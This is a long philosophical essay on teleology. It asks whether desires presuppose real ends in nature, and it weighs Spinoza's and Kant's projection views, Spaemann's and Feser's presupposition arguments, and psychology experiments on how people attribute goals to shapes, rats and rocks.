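# Whether desires and other intentional states require real ends in nature, and what animal behaviour shows about projection

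## Ends, desires, intentional states and projection

Teleology is directedness at ends, or the explanation of things by their ends, where an end is that for the sake of which something happens or is done. Philosophers have argued since Plato and Aristotle about whether nature contains ends of its own or whether people, who have purposes themselves, read purposes into it. The question arises, for example, when a hungry rat crosses a box to a dish of food and an observer says that it wants to eat.

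Some of that description plainly belongs to the rat. Its stomach is empty, and it walks across the floor and stops at the dish. Some of it belongs to the watcher, who chose the English words and knows from her own case what hunger feels like. The rest is harder to assign, because "wants" attributes a state of mind to the rat, and "to eat" gives both that state and the walk an end. Do the wanting and the end belong to the rat as its empty stomach does, or has the watcher supplied them? The answer depends a good deal on what the terms mean, and philosophers and biologists have used several of them in more than one way.

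### Ends, goals and functions

Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, point out that "teleology" can mean either a phenomenon that calls for explanation or a form of explanation. When a rat keeps reaching the food wherever the experimenter puts it, that behaviour is the phenomenon. Saying that the rat crosses the box in order to eat is an explanation, and someone could accept that the behaviour occurs but reject the explanation.

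Behaviour that reaches, or tends to reach, one outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances is usually called goal-directed. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), sets out the two marks of it that philosophers of biology have looked for since the 1940s. Behaviour is plastic if it can arrive at the outcome by different routes or from different initial positions, and persistent if it changes to make up for whatever gets in the way. An experimenter can test for both without knowing anything about a rat's brain, by starting the rat from another corner or laying a board across its path. These marks may be too broad, since a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom from any point on the side and after any nudge. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a condition about the independence of a system's parts to exclude the ball, while others accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree.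 On either view, "goal-directed" describes a pattern of behaviour, which leaves open whether the pattern amounts to having an end.

An end is intrinsic if it is the thing's own and extrinsic if a user or maker gives it. A dish has the end of holding food only because someone made it or uses it for that. Plato thought of the whole world in much the same way, as the work of a divine craftsman who imposed order on it from outside, whereas Aristotle placed the ends of living things within them, in the needs that go with each animal's way of life. A laboratory rat may have ends of both kinds. Serving the experimenter's study of how rats learn is an extrinsic end, while eating, if it is an end of the rat's at all, is intrinsic.

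A function is what a part or trait is for, and a goal is what a whole system's behaviour is directed at. A rat's heart has the function of pumping blood, but the heart itself has no goal. Function is also narrower than usefulness, since noses are useful for holding up spectacles but that is not their function. On many accounts a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart does. Philosophers dispute what gives a trait its function. Some appeal to selected functions, the effects for which natural selection or learning favoured a trait or its predecessors. Tugby argues instead that functions depend on goals, so that a heart has its function because pumping contributes to a goal of the whole animal.

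### Teleonomy

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic". He complained that biologists had become so wary of purposes that they would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He wanted to let them describe what the turtle was doing without implying that the egg-laying had caused the walk up the beach. He blamed that implication on Aristotle, but Dresow and Love reply that Aristotle carefully distinguished what a thing is for from what produces it.

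The word "teleonomy" caught on for a while, and its meaning broadened. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used it only for processes that run on a program, such as a warbler's migration, which he thought runs on a genetic one. He therefore did not apply it to evolution, which has no program and no set goal. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod applied it to everything in an organism that serves reproduction, including anatomy as well as behaviour. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, finds that biologists have rarely distinguished clearly between teleonomy and teleology. Dresow and Love conclude that "teleonomy" is more or less a synonym for goal-directedness, with disputed boundaries.

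The new word did not settle whether the rat has an end. Mayr wrote that biologists may legitimately speak of purpose when a program governs an animal's behaviour, and called this "a purely mechanistic purposiveness". Yet Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, reads Mayr as holding that the warbler has no real purpose, because it has no intention and does not represent what it is doing. The two descriptions differ over whether a purpose with a wholly mechanical basis counts as a purpose, which is close to what was in dispute before anyone coined the term.

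### Desire and intentionality

People usually recognise desire by its effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She will typically make some, enjoy the thought of it, dislike being without it and find her mind going back to it. Theories of desire disagree about which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, the motivational view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher of action, wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and rats show that sign. But someone can want a thing without trying to get it, as when they crave a mango and can't face going to the shop. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) contrasts the motivational view with another, on which desires are positive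 evaluations. Rats are a difficult case for this second view, at least if evaluating a thing positively means representing it as good, because they seem to want to get away from cats and it is doubtful that they represent anything as good.

Desires are also about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. It has no special tie to doing things on purpose, and beliefs, hopes and hatreds have it as much as intentions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and likens the mind to a bow that can be aimed at different targets. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, saw that this relation is strange because its object need not exist. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both of them exist, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes. Likewise, if the experimenter has emptied the dish and the rat wants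 the food in it, the rat wants something that isn't there.

The content of an intentional state is what it is about. The rat may believe that there is food in the dish and desire that it eat some. A desire's satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would fulfil it. As *Desire's Own Reasons* puts it, a desire for x is satisfied just in case x obtains. Saying what x is can be hard. Nora might want to have a cup of tea or to drink one, and might want it soon or someday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire suggests that the desire of an owl hunting a vole also has a specific content, most likely that it eat the vole soon, and one could suggest the same for the rat. But Nora might also protest that she had not got what she wanted if the tea were laced with arsenic. The watcher can't tell from the rat's walk across the box whether poisoned pellets would leave its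 desire unsatisfied.

Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Anscombe, and Sobel and Copp (2001) quote it in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* before criticising the accounts that grew from it. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. A belief is like the detective's list because it should match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because its aim is for the world to match it.

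Without the example of the lists, it is less clear what direction of fit means. It may mean that the world ought to conform to desires, or only that desires tend to cause the world to conform. PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation* speaks of states that "function" to make the world fit the mind. "Aim" and "function" are words for ends, so a philosopher who uses them to define desire has brought ends into the definition, whether or not those ends turn out to be harmless.

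### Projection, and three senses of "genuine"

Projection is attributing to a thing a feature that comes from the observer's own mind. Critics from Spinoza onward have held that we project ends onto nature. Woodford distinguishes several attitudes a biologist might take toward such ends, and they also apply to the watcher's remark about the rat. An error theorist would call the remark false because the rat has no end. A Kantian might agree that strictly speaking the rat has none, but still find it useful or even necessary to describe the animal as if it had one. Woodford thinks this is probably the dominant view in the philosophy of biology. A Darwinian realist would call the remark true because natural selection has produced animals that really do have goals. The watcher may well have reached her description by imagining herself hungry, but that explains only where she got the idea and leaves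 open whether the rat has the feature too.

Calling the rat's end "real" or "genuine" can mean that it does not depend on observers, that it cannot be reduced to facts involving no purposes, or that it is good for the rat.

If eating is still the rat's end when nobody is watching or recording the trial, that end is independent of observers. The term "genuine end" is best kept for this sense alone. A genuine end may still depend on the rat's own mind, since it may consist in the rat's having a certain desire, but it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the rat.

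An end of this sort could still be reducible. When the rat's blood sugar falls, cells in its brain change their firing, and it turns toward the smell of food. Nagel thought that descriptions of goals could in principle be replaced by descriptions of how a system's parts compensate for changes. If he was right, the rat's having an end is a complicated fact about such compensation. That fact would not depend on an observer, just as a storm is only moving air and water but needs no one to watch it. Tugby, who rejects Nagel's reduction, calls teleological properties "genuine, irreducible features of the world", but a property could be genuine without being irreducible. Even if people cannot do without the idea of an end, it does not follow that the end is independent of observers. Kant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) presents him, held that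 human beings inevitably understand living things as teleological systems, and that the teleology is only apparent.

An end also need not be good for the animal that has it. A rat that crosses the box to poisoned bait has an end if any rat does, and reaching it will kill the rat. The point doesn't depend on counting poisoned bait as food, because a rat can also eat wholesome pellets until it is ill. Something can also be good for a rat without being one of its ends, such as a power cut that spares it an electric shock. Even irreducible ends need not be good for the things that have them. Some Aristotelians hold that every causal power is directed toward its own exercise, and on that view the poison's power to stop a heart is directed at an outcome that does the poison no good. Aristotle himself connected ends with goodness, since he explained an animal's parts by what is best for an animal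 of its kind, but that connection is a substantial thesis about nature and doesn't follow from the meaning of "end".

### Ends without causes in the future or designers

Mayr said that biologists distrust teleology partly because it seems to require a future outcome to cause a present event, and partly because it seems to attribute a mind to things that have none. The first worry fails in the case of the empty dish, because the rat crosses the box but no eating follows that could have caused the crossing. Tugby makes the same point with a knife, which can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

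Whatever causes the rat to move must already exist when it sets off. In human beings, according to *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023), an end that the agent represents in advance influences the choice of means, and perhaps something similar happens in rats. Natural selection offers an explanation that doesn't require representation. Dresow and Love explain that biologists can account for a trait by what earlier instances of it did, so the effects that explain the trait are in the past. Rats would then head for the smell of food because ancestors that did so ate and left offspring.

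This removes the backward cause but leaves the harder problem of what determines which outcome the behaviour was for when that outcome never comes. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at a door nobody opens. Whether the dog would leave if the door opened doesn't settle whether its end is to get out. It might feel freezing air on its nose and decide to stay, though its end until then could still have been to get out.

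A real end doesn't need a designer either. Someone made the box for a purpose, but it doesn't follow that anyone made the rat for one. Aristotle thought it absurd to deny that there are ends in nature merely because we see no agent deliberating. Darwin explained how animals come to be well fitted to their lives without a benevolent creator. His readers have disagreed about whether he got rid of ends or gave them a legitimate basis, but neither view requires that anyone designed the rat.

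### The presupposition argument and the animal reply

According to the presupposition argument, only a creature with desires can project ends onto things, and a desire is itself directed at an end. Since creatures with desires are part of nature, nature contains some ends that are not projections. Spaemann defends a version of this argument in *Teleología natural y acción*.

According to the animal reply, a rat's movement toward food is directed at an end, and would be even if nobody had ever watched or described a rat. At least some ends therefore exist without anyone projecting them.

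## The claim that ends in nature are projections of human desire

The best-known case that people read ends into nature comes from the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677). In the appendix to its first part, he says that all final causes, the ends that supposedly explain why things happen, are "nothing but human fictions". He explains how people came to believe in them, then argues separately that the belief is false.

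In the appendix to part 1 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza starts from two things he thinks everyone must admit. People are born ignorant of the causes of things, and they all want what is useful to them and know that they want it. Since they notice their wants but not what causes them, they think themselves free. Since they always act to get something useful, they ask what any event was for, and stop asking once somebody tells them. If nobody can tell them, they consider what end would have led them to do such a thing themselves.

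People also find many useful things around them, such as teeth for chewing, plants and animals for eating, and the sun for seeing by. They think of these things as means, and since they know they didn't make them, they conclude that somebody else made them for human use. Knowing nothing about this maker's character, they model it on their own, and so come to believe in gods who look after human beings in return for worship. Storms, earthquakes and diseases ought to have counted against this theory, but believers attributed them to the gods' anger. When disasters struck the pious as often as the impious, believers replied that the gods' judgments surpass human understanding. Spinoza thinks the error might have lasted for ever if mathematics, which deals with the properties of figures and not their purposes, had not given people another standard of truth.

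Almost all the ends in Spinoza's account are extrinsic, such as plants existing for whoever eats them and the sun for whoever sees by it. The account may well be right about how someone comes to believe that grass exists for the sake of sheep, but it has much less to do with whether a sheep has an end of its own when it looks for grass.

Spinoza first argues that the belief in natural ends is false because it turns nature upside down, reversing cause and effect. If rain fell so that crops would grow, for instance, the growth would explain the rain that produced it. He also argues that the things God produces directly are the most perfect, but if God made them as means to later things, the later things would have to be better. And a God who acted for an end would want something he lacked. These arguments rest on Spinoza's view that everything follows necessarily from the nature of God, whom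 he identifies with Nature. He also ridicules how his opponents argue. If a stone falls off a roof and kills a man, they ask why the wind was blowing just then, why the man was passing, and what caused each of those things, until the other side runs out of answers and has to appeal to God's will.

The charge of reversing cause and effect succeeds only against someone who thinks a future outcome produces its own cause. Lin (2006), in *Teleology and Human Action in Spinoza*, gives the example of a man who makes a cutting remark to humiliate a rival. Although the humiliation comes after the remark, the man's desire for it comes before and can cause the remark in the ordinary way. The arguments about God also don't apply to human beings, since, as Lin says, people obviously want things they lack.

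### The builder's appetite

Spinoza gives his own account of human ends in Part IV of the *Ethics*. When people say that habitation is the final cause of a house, he thinks they mean only that a man imagined the comforts of living in a house and so had an appetite to build one. This appetite is an efficient cause, meaning that it comes before the house and brings it about. People take it for a starting point because they don't know what caused it. A few pages later, Spinoza defines the end for the sake of which we do something as a desire or, in Edwin Curley's translation, an appetite.

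According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001), Spinoza holds that every particular thing strives to persevere in its being, and that human desire is this striving, which he calls "appetite" in humans, together with consciousness of it. Human beings are not exceptions to nature's laws, so their desires should have the same kind of explanation as everything else.

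Spinoza defines the end of building a house as an appetite. This is odd, because the end seems to be living in the house. His definition has the advantage of keeping all the causes in the past, since the appetite existed before the building began, whereas living in the house comes later and may never happen. But the appetite was for something, and Spinoza has to mention what it was for when he says that the man imagined the comforts of a home.

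Spinoza says that habitation as a final cause is nothing but an appetite, and it is also unclear whether this definition explains ends or gets rid of them. The phrase "nothing but" allows either reading, since we can believe in lightning while saying that it is nothing but an electrical discharge, or deny that there was a ghost by saying that it was nothing but a curtain. Spinoza's readers have taken him both ways. Oliva, in *Spinoza's critique of final causes*, maintains that Part IV does not revise the criticism in Part I at all.

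### Whether Spinoza denies that people have ends

Nobody disputes that Spinoza rejected divine purposes. Jonathan Bennett, in *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984), argued that his principles rule out human ones too. As Lin sets out the argument, what a body can cause depends on its intrinsic properties, such as its size, shape and motion. Spinoza thinks that ideas correspond to bodies one for one and cause each other in the same order, so what an idea can cause must also depend on its intrinsic properties. But what an idea represents depends on its causal history, which isn't intrinsic. If a brick wall scratched a watch, a perfect duplicate of the watch would have the same scratch without ever having touched the wall. So what an idea represents makes no difference to what it causes. A man's desire to humiliate his rival may cause his cutting remark, but not because it is a desire to humiliate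 anyone. Lin compares this to the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass because of its pitch and loudness, not because of what her words mean.

Bennett admitted that Spinoza often writes as if people act for ends, and concluded that Spinoza was inconsistent. Curley replied that the appendix depends on human ends. Spinoza introduces the prejudice as the belief that natural things act "as men do, on account of an end", and his explanation of it depends on people seeking their own advantage. Lin concedes that the words "as men do" could be part of the prejudice. The later statement that "men act always on account of an end" is harder to read that way, because Spinoza presents it as a consequence of his own assumptions. Lin also points to the psychology of Part III, where people strive to bring about whatever they imagine will lead to joy. Without such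 claims, Spinoza would lose much of his ethics.

Lin answers Bennett's argument by denying that all the causal powers of ideas are intrinsic. He says that an emotion caused in us by an outside object gets some of its power from that object. Greetis (2010), in *Spinoza's Rejection of Teleology*, objects that this reading depends on a translation. Lin has Spinoza define the power of such an emotion by the power of an external cause "paired" with our own, whereas most translators use "compared". Greetis concludes that Spinoza rejected all ends and, contrary to what Bennett thought, did so consistently.

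Harrop (2025), in *Spinoza on Teleology, Action, and Explanatory Overdetermination*, reaches a similar conclusion from Spinoza's naturalism, the view that the same laws hold for everything. If so, ends are all or nothing, and a single thing that doesn't act for an end is enough to show that nothing does. Harrop finds his example in the builder, whose appetite Spinoza calls an efficient cause. He adds two arguments from other parts of the system:

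- In Spinoza's strict sense, a person acts only when her own nature fully explains what she does, and she can then understand it adequately. To have something as an end she must think of it as future, which requires imagination, and Spinoza classes imagination as inadequate knowledge. So nobody can both act, in this sense, and have an end.
- An effect can have only one adequate cause. If the laws of motion give a complete explanation of what a body does, there is no room for another explanation by ends.

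Carvalho (2020), in *The Issue Of Teleology In Spinoza*, argues instead from the case against God having ends. On this reading, Spinoza thinks that an agent has an end only if it can choose freely among several possibilities. God can't choose freely because everything God does is necessary, and finite things can't either because their activity is just God's activity in a limited form.

Harrop makes a strong case that Spinoza wanted no explanation by ends in addition to explanation by efficient causes. But he sets a demanding standard for teleology, on which a correct teleological explanation must refer essentially to the endpoint of a process. He considers the suggestion that the builder's idea of a future home explains the builder's actions, and replies that this idea only represents the endpoint and belongs at the start of the process. By that standard, a woman who goes to the kitchen because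 she wants bread is not an example of teleology. Someone who thinks that ends can be reducible will say that she still has an end, which consists in her wanting bread. Nothing in the passage about the house suggests that the builder has his appetite only because someone describes him as having it. So even if Harrop is right, Spinoza may have denied only that the builder's end is something in addition to efficient causes, not that the builder has a genuine end.

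Whether Spinoza has to answer the presupposition argument depends on this dispute. According to that argument, projecting ends requires desires, and desires are themselves directed at real ends. If Curley and Lin are right, Spinoza already accepts the conclusion and objects only to attributing ends to God or to nature as a whole. If Bennett, Greetis or Harrop is right, the argument is a serious challenge to him. His explanation of the prejudice starts with people who seek what is useful to them, and he would have to restate it without implying that their seeking is directed at anything. His definition of an end as an appetite may have been a step toward that, but it doesn't explain what makes an appetite an appetite for a house.

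### Kant on what people cannot know

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), agreed with Spinoza that usefulness proves nothing about purposes. When the sea withdrew from parts of northern Europe, it left sand in which pine forests grew well, but pines had nothing to do with why the sea withdrew. Snow lets people in Lapland travel by sleigh, and reindeer pull the sleighs, but Kant saw no reason why anyone had to live there.

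Kant thought that living things differ from artefacts such as watches. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It makes its own material as it grows, and its leaves keep alive the trunk that feeds them. In a watch, one wheel moves another but doesn't produce it, and a broken watch doesn't mend itself. Kant called a thing a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself, as a tree seems to be. Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, identifies two conditions in this idea. The parts must be there because of what they do in the whole, and they, rather than an outside craftsman, must be responsible for how the whole is organised.

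Kant argued that nobody can know whether anything in nature meets both conditions. Somebody may build a house for the rent it will bring in, but the rent can help to explain the house only because somebody thought of it beforehand. Kant reasoned that, in the same way, if a tree's leaves are there because of what they do for the tree, some mind responsible for nature must first have had the idea of the whole tree. People know of no such mind, so although they can't help judging a tree to be a natural purpose, they can't know that it is one. Kant wrote that we "merely add this concept to nature's products in our thought".

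Kant's view resembles Spinoza's, but Kant did not conclude that the concept is false of trees. He said that no Newton would ever explain how a mere blade of grass is produced by natural laws without any intention behind them. He added that it would be presumptuous to claim that mechanism could not have produced it. He thought people were in no position to say whether it could have. This is more cautious than saying that purposes in living things are only apparent, which is a claim to know that they aren't real.

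The concept is useful in the meantime. An anatomist who assumes that every part of an animal has a purpose will ask what each part does. Kreines explains that these questions lead the anatomist to look for mechanisms that might otherwise have been missed. Philosophers who explain purposes by natural selection don't appeal to a designing mind, but Kreines thinks they need a different analysis of purpose from Kant's.

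An argument that starts with human desire is less of a problem for Kant than for Spinoza. Kant took it for granted that people build houses for the sake of rent, and wrote that the concept of purposes in human art has "objective reality". His doubts are about how organisms came to have their parts, and someone could share those doubts and still think that a sheep is looking for grass.

### Experiments on seeing goals where there are none

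Spinoza and Kant relied on reflection for their claims about how people think. Psychologists have since tested how readily people see goals.

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle that has a flap like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living things, nearly always people, who chased and fought each other. Ratajska, Brown and Chabris repeated the study in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* (2020) and again found that people tended to describe the shapes as agents, though some did so much more than others.

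The tendency may start very early. *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, uses Dennett's term for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent. The experimenters repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger one, until the infants lost interest. Then they removed the barrier. In some trials the small circle went straight to the large one, and in others it jumped as before. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement many times. Infants in a control group, who had first seen the circle jump when no barrier stood in its way, showed no such preference. The experimenters concluded that the infants had taken the circle to have a goal and expected it to get there efficiently. Csibra and colleagues later reported similar results at nine months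 but not at six.

Longer looking shows that an infant found something unexpected, but not what the infant had in mind, and other methods have given less support for the idea that infants attribute goals. Ganglmayer, Attig, Daum and Paulus (2019), working in two laboratories, used eye-tracking to find out where infants expected a moving agent or hand to go after two objects had swapped places. The infants looked along the old path, not toward the old goal. The study tried to replicate a different experiment from the one with the circles, so it doesn't refute that one, but it gives reason not to assume that infants see goals everywhere.

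In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), Deborah Kelemen asked American schoolchildren to choose between physical explanations and explanations by purpose. Younger children tended to prefer purposes. For example, they tended to choose the explanation that rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them over the explanation that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. Adults mostly chose the physical explanations. But Kelemen and Rosset, in *The Human Function Compunction* (2009), found that American undergraduates accepted more false purpose explanations when they had to answer within about three seconds. One of the statements tested was that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) found the same effect of time pressure in physical scientists at leading American universities, although the scientists accepted fewer of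 these explanations overall. Rottman and colleagues (2017) also found it in China, so the effect is less likely to come simply from growing up in a society where most people believe in a creator.

Taken together, these studies are good evidence that people attribute purposes too freely, although someone who agrees in three seconds that the sun shines so that plants can photosynthesise may mean only that plants need sunlight. The studies are weaker evidence for Spinoza's explanation, which is that people consider what would have moved them and then suppose that nature exists for human use. Children thought that rocks were pointy to protect themselves from animals, which is no use to human beings. And if nine-month-olds do expect a circle to take the shortest way to its goal, they are very unlikely to have formed that expectation by reflecting on their own motives.

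### From a bias to a conclusion about nature

Spinoza says that the falsity of belief in final causes is already evident, partly from the causes he has found for that belief. If people would see ends in nature whether or not there were any, then their seeing them is no sign that there are any. But this does not show that there are none, just as seeing faces in clouds and electrical sockets does not show that there are no real faces.

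How much a bias towards seeing goals should undermine a judgment that something has a goal depends partly on how common goals are. Suppose an observer attributes a goal to 95 of every 100 things that have one, and to 40 of every 100 that don't. If half of the things she looks at have goals, her attributions will be right about 70 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred has a goal, they will be right about 2 per cent of the time. But how common goals are is the question her judgments were supposed to help answer. A critic who says that her attributions are always wrong has already assumed that nothing she looks at has a goal.

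The experimenters could count answers as mistakes only because they had independent knowledge. Geologists know how rocks get their shape, and the explanation doesn't involve rocks protecting themselves from animals. Heider and Simmel knew that their triangles wanted nothing, because they had moved the triangles themselves. They had also planned those movements, so the students were wrong about the triangles but right to see somebody's purposes at work in the film. There is no such independent proof that it is a mistake to attribute a desire for food to a hungry rat, and finding out whether it is would require studying rats.

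The experiments do show that appearances are weak evidence of desire. An observer who says that the rat looks as if it wants the food might have said the same of a triangle, so her impression should carry little weight. She needs evidence that would distinguish a rat from a triangle, such as what the rat does when it is no longer hungry or when the experimenter moves the dish.

Projection explains why someone watching the rat says that it wants to eat, but not why the rat gets to the dish from every corner of the box, which it would do even if nobody were watching. A defender of Spinoza could say that if projection explains why people talk about ends, nobody needs to suppose that there are any. This would be persuasive if the talk were all there was to explain, but the rat's behaviour also needs an explanation.

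## The argument that desire already presupposes real ends

A critic who says that the watcher reads her own purposes into the rat has said that she has purposes. The presupposition argument starts from this admission. It can be set out like this:

1. Only a being with desires or other intentional states can project an end onto something.
2. Desires and other intentional states are directed at ends.
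3. Beings that have such states are part of nature.
4. So if anyone projects ends, some ends in nature are not projections.

By accepting premise 1, the critic admits that there are desires, so anyone who already grants that people want things can start from premise 2. The conclusion requires only one person who projects, so it would hold even if the watcher were wrong about every rat, rock and triangle she saw. For the same reason, the conclusion does not help her show that she is right about the rat.

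### The regress of projectors

The critic might reply that the watcher's own ends are projections too. Suppose a psychologist behind a one-way mirror says that the watcher wants to understand rats, and she has that end only because he attributes it to her. Then the psychologist is projecting, and by premise 1 he must have desires. If he has those only because a third person attributes them to him, that person must have desires as well, and so on.

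There have not been infinitely many observers, so the series must either stop or form a circle. In a circle, the watcher would have ends because the psychologist attributed them to her, and he would have ends because she attributed them to him. But each would already need ends in order to attribute them to the other. The same problem arises if the watcher attributes ends to herself, unless someone can explain how she does so without intentional states. The series must therefore stop with somebody whose ends nobody projected.

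The regress matters only if describing a thing as having an end can give it one, much as people can make a piece of paper money by accepting it as payment. If projecting an end instead means attributing it to something that lacks it, the critic's reply fails without the regress. A watcher whose ends were all projections in that sense would have no ends, so by premises 1 and 2 she could not project any.

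The series could also stop with God. Thomas Aquinas compared natural things to an arrow, which gets its direction from the archer. Spaemann notes that William of Ockham and John Buridan later concluded that only conscious agents act for ends. If human beings also get their direction from outside, the only unprojected ends might be God's, and most believers do not count God as part of nature. But as Spaemann reads him, Aquinas thought that God, unlike a human archer, builds the direction into the things he makes. On that view a hungry man has an end of his own, even if God gave it to him. Feser (2009), an American philosopher who follows Aquinas, uses Christopher Shields's name "teleological intentionalism" for the view that nature has ends only because a divine mind put them there. The regress gives no reason to prefer Aristotle's view, on which natural ends need no such source.

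### Spaemann on denying ends and on hunger

The German philosopher Robert Spaemann gives two arguments of this kind in his essay *The Unrelinquishability of Teleology*. Feser (2010) quotes and develops them in *Spaemann on teleology*.

Spaemann's first argument is that people who try to rid nature of purposes do so with an aim. If their theory leaves no room for aims, it misdescribes their own work. In his earlier paper on natural teleology, Spaemann makes the same point about behaviourism, which tried to explain action without the agent's own understanding of what she was doing. He thinks it had to fail, at the latest, when applied to the behaviourist's own theorising.

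A behaviourist could explain her own book in behaviourist terms. She could say, for example, that colleagues praised her early papers, so she wrote more. This is uncomfortable for her, because she presumably also thinks she wrote the book because the evidence supported it, but it is not a contradiction. Someone who shouts that nobody is shouting says something false, but it would have been true if he had kept quiet. Spaemann's argument likewise shows at most that nobody can purposely deny that purposes exist and be right, not that a world without purposes is impossible.

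Spaemann's second argument addresses people who accept that human beings have ends but think that ends first appeared with conscious human action. Someone who decides whether to eat or to fast is already hungry, and her hunger already tends toward eating. Her decision either follows that tendency or resists it. "We are not stones that will and act," he writes, but living beings that do. He adds that one can help only a being that is directed toward something and is too weak to reach it. A passer-by can help a beetle struggling on its back, but there is no such thing as helping a stone up a hill.

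Feser argues that his desire for food arises from a source outside his control, before he chooses whether to act on it. The desire is therefore directed at something before the chosen act is. He adds that other animals have this earlier kind of directedness even if they never choose anything.

Spaemann and Feser are surely right that nobody decides to be hungry, and that a hunger striker needs a hunger to resist. Some ends are therefore not chosen. But hunger is still something a creature feels, so the example shows only that some ends come from desires rather than decisions. It doesn't show that any ends exist apart from desire. It is also doubtful that every action builds on a natural drive. Spaemann allows that society may supply the needs and impulses from which people act, and a desire supplied that way, such as a craving for a fashionable coat, is poor evidence about nature.

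One could also doubt that hunger is directed at eating before anyone learns what to do about it. It might be only an unpleasant feeling that people discover they can get rid of with food. Rosenberg (2022) suggests in *How to be an Eliminativist* that a pain, similarly, seems to be about the injured place because people have learned to connect the two. But newborn babies suck before they have had a meal, so learning can't be the whole explanation for hunger. It is still unclear whether a baby's hunger is about milk or just sets off the sucking.

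Spaemann is more cautious than Feser about what this proves. In the earlier paper he says that a purely theoretical view of nature leaves the question of teleology open. He compares seeing an end in a natural process to interpreting what a person does. If a man runs to a station and then buys cigarettes from a machine, an observer can't be certain whether he was running to get cigarettes or had missed his train. Spaemann concludes that teleology is a postulate of reason, something people must assume to understand themselves as both natural and active. If they refuse to see anything human in nature, he says, they will become an anthropomorphism to themselves. But as with Kant, needing the idea of an end doesn't make the end real.

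### What projecting requires

People often project without any purpose, although one reader commenting under Feser's post asked how a projection could fail to be a case of final causality itself. The hurried undergraduates who accepted that the sun shines for the sake of plants, for example, were probably not trying to achieve anything by it. Premise 1 requires only that creatures who project have desires or other intentional states, not that they project for a purpose.

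To project a feature is to attribute to something else a feature that comes from one's own mind, but the mind need not have that feature itself. Philosophers who think that people project colours onto tomatoes, for example, don't think that minds are red. They think that something in the visual system makes tomatoes look red although nothing is red. Perhaps something in the brain of a person watching a rat makes the rat look purposeful in the same way, although neither the person nor the rat has a purpose.

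Even so, she takes the rat to have an end, and taking something to be so is an intentional state. Premise 1 is therefore plausible if it requires only some kind of intentional state, but premise 2 then looks false. The watcher's belief that the rat is hungry is about the rat, but she doesn't believe it for the sake of the rat or anything else. Some desires also have no end in the relevant sense. Nora may wish that it had not rained yesterday, but she does nothing for the sake of a dry yesterday.

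"Directed" can mean that a state is about something or that it aims at something, and Feser's argument depends on not separating the two. He says that denying irreducible teleology in nature is just denying that material things have any inherent directedness beyond themselves. Since thoughts have such directedness, he concludes that a consistent opponent of teleology must deny that there are minds. An opponent can answer that a thought about Julius Caesar is about him without aiming at him. She can also accept that thoughts are directed but deny that their directedness is a basic feature of the world, because it can be reduced to something else. Feser would need to show that nothing can be about anything unless it is for something, or that aboutness can't be reduced.

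The argument is stronger if it is limited to desires that lead people to act. Its supporters then need a different reason for premise 1, and they can take one from Spinoza, whose explanation of projection starts from the fact that people seek what is useful to them. Spaemann similarly claims that someone who had never found himself wanting anything could not understand what an end is.

### From desirers to the rest of nature

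The conclusion that there are ends in nature is easy to overstate. If Nora is part of nature and wants tea, then nature contains something that has an end, but nature itself need not have one, just as a museum containing a thief who plans to steal a painting need not have a plan. Spinoza mainly attacked the belief that things like rain exist for human use, and Nora's desire for tea doesn't answer that criticism or Kant's doubts about trees.

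Extending the argument from people to other living things requires showing that they are similar in the right way. Feser's step from human hunger to animal hunger is short, since rats also have empty stomachs and look for food. Spaemann goes further and says that we understand a plant's uptake of water teleologically by a remote analogy with people's visits to taverns. This analogy is weak because people go to taverns when they want a drink, and the argument gave no reason to think that something without wants has ends.

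Followers of Aquinas disagree about how much such comparisons can show. *An Aristotelian-Thomist Responds to Edward Feser's "Teleology"* (2010) criticises Feser for writing as if human action were no model at all for action toward an end in nature. Feser has a separate reason for finding ends throughout nature. He thinks that every cause is directed at its effect, a claim that doesn't depend on anything about desire.

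A dualist can resist premise 3 by holding that minds are not physical and don't belong to nature, so that people may have real ends while nature has none. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim that all ends are projections. The dualist must also account for hunger. If hunger belongs to the immaterial mind, hungry rats seem to need immaterial minds too, and if it belongs to the body, nature contains desires after all. The dualist could say that rats are machines and only human hunger is a real desire, but then two very similar bodily conditions would have to differ in kind.

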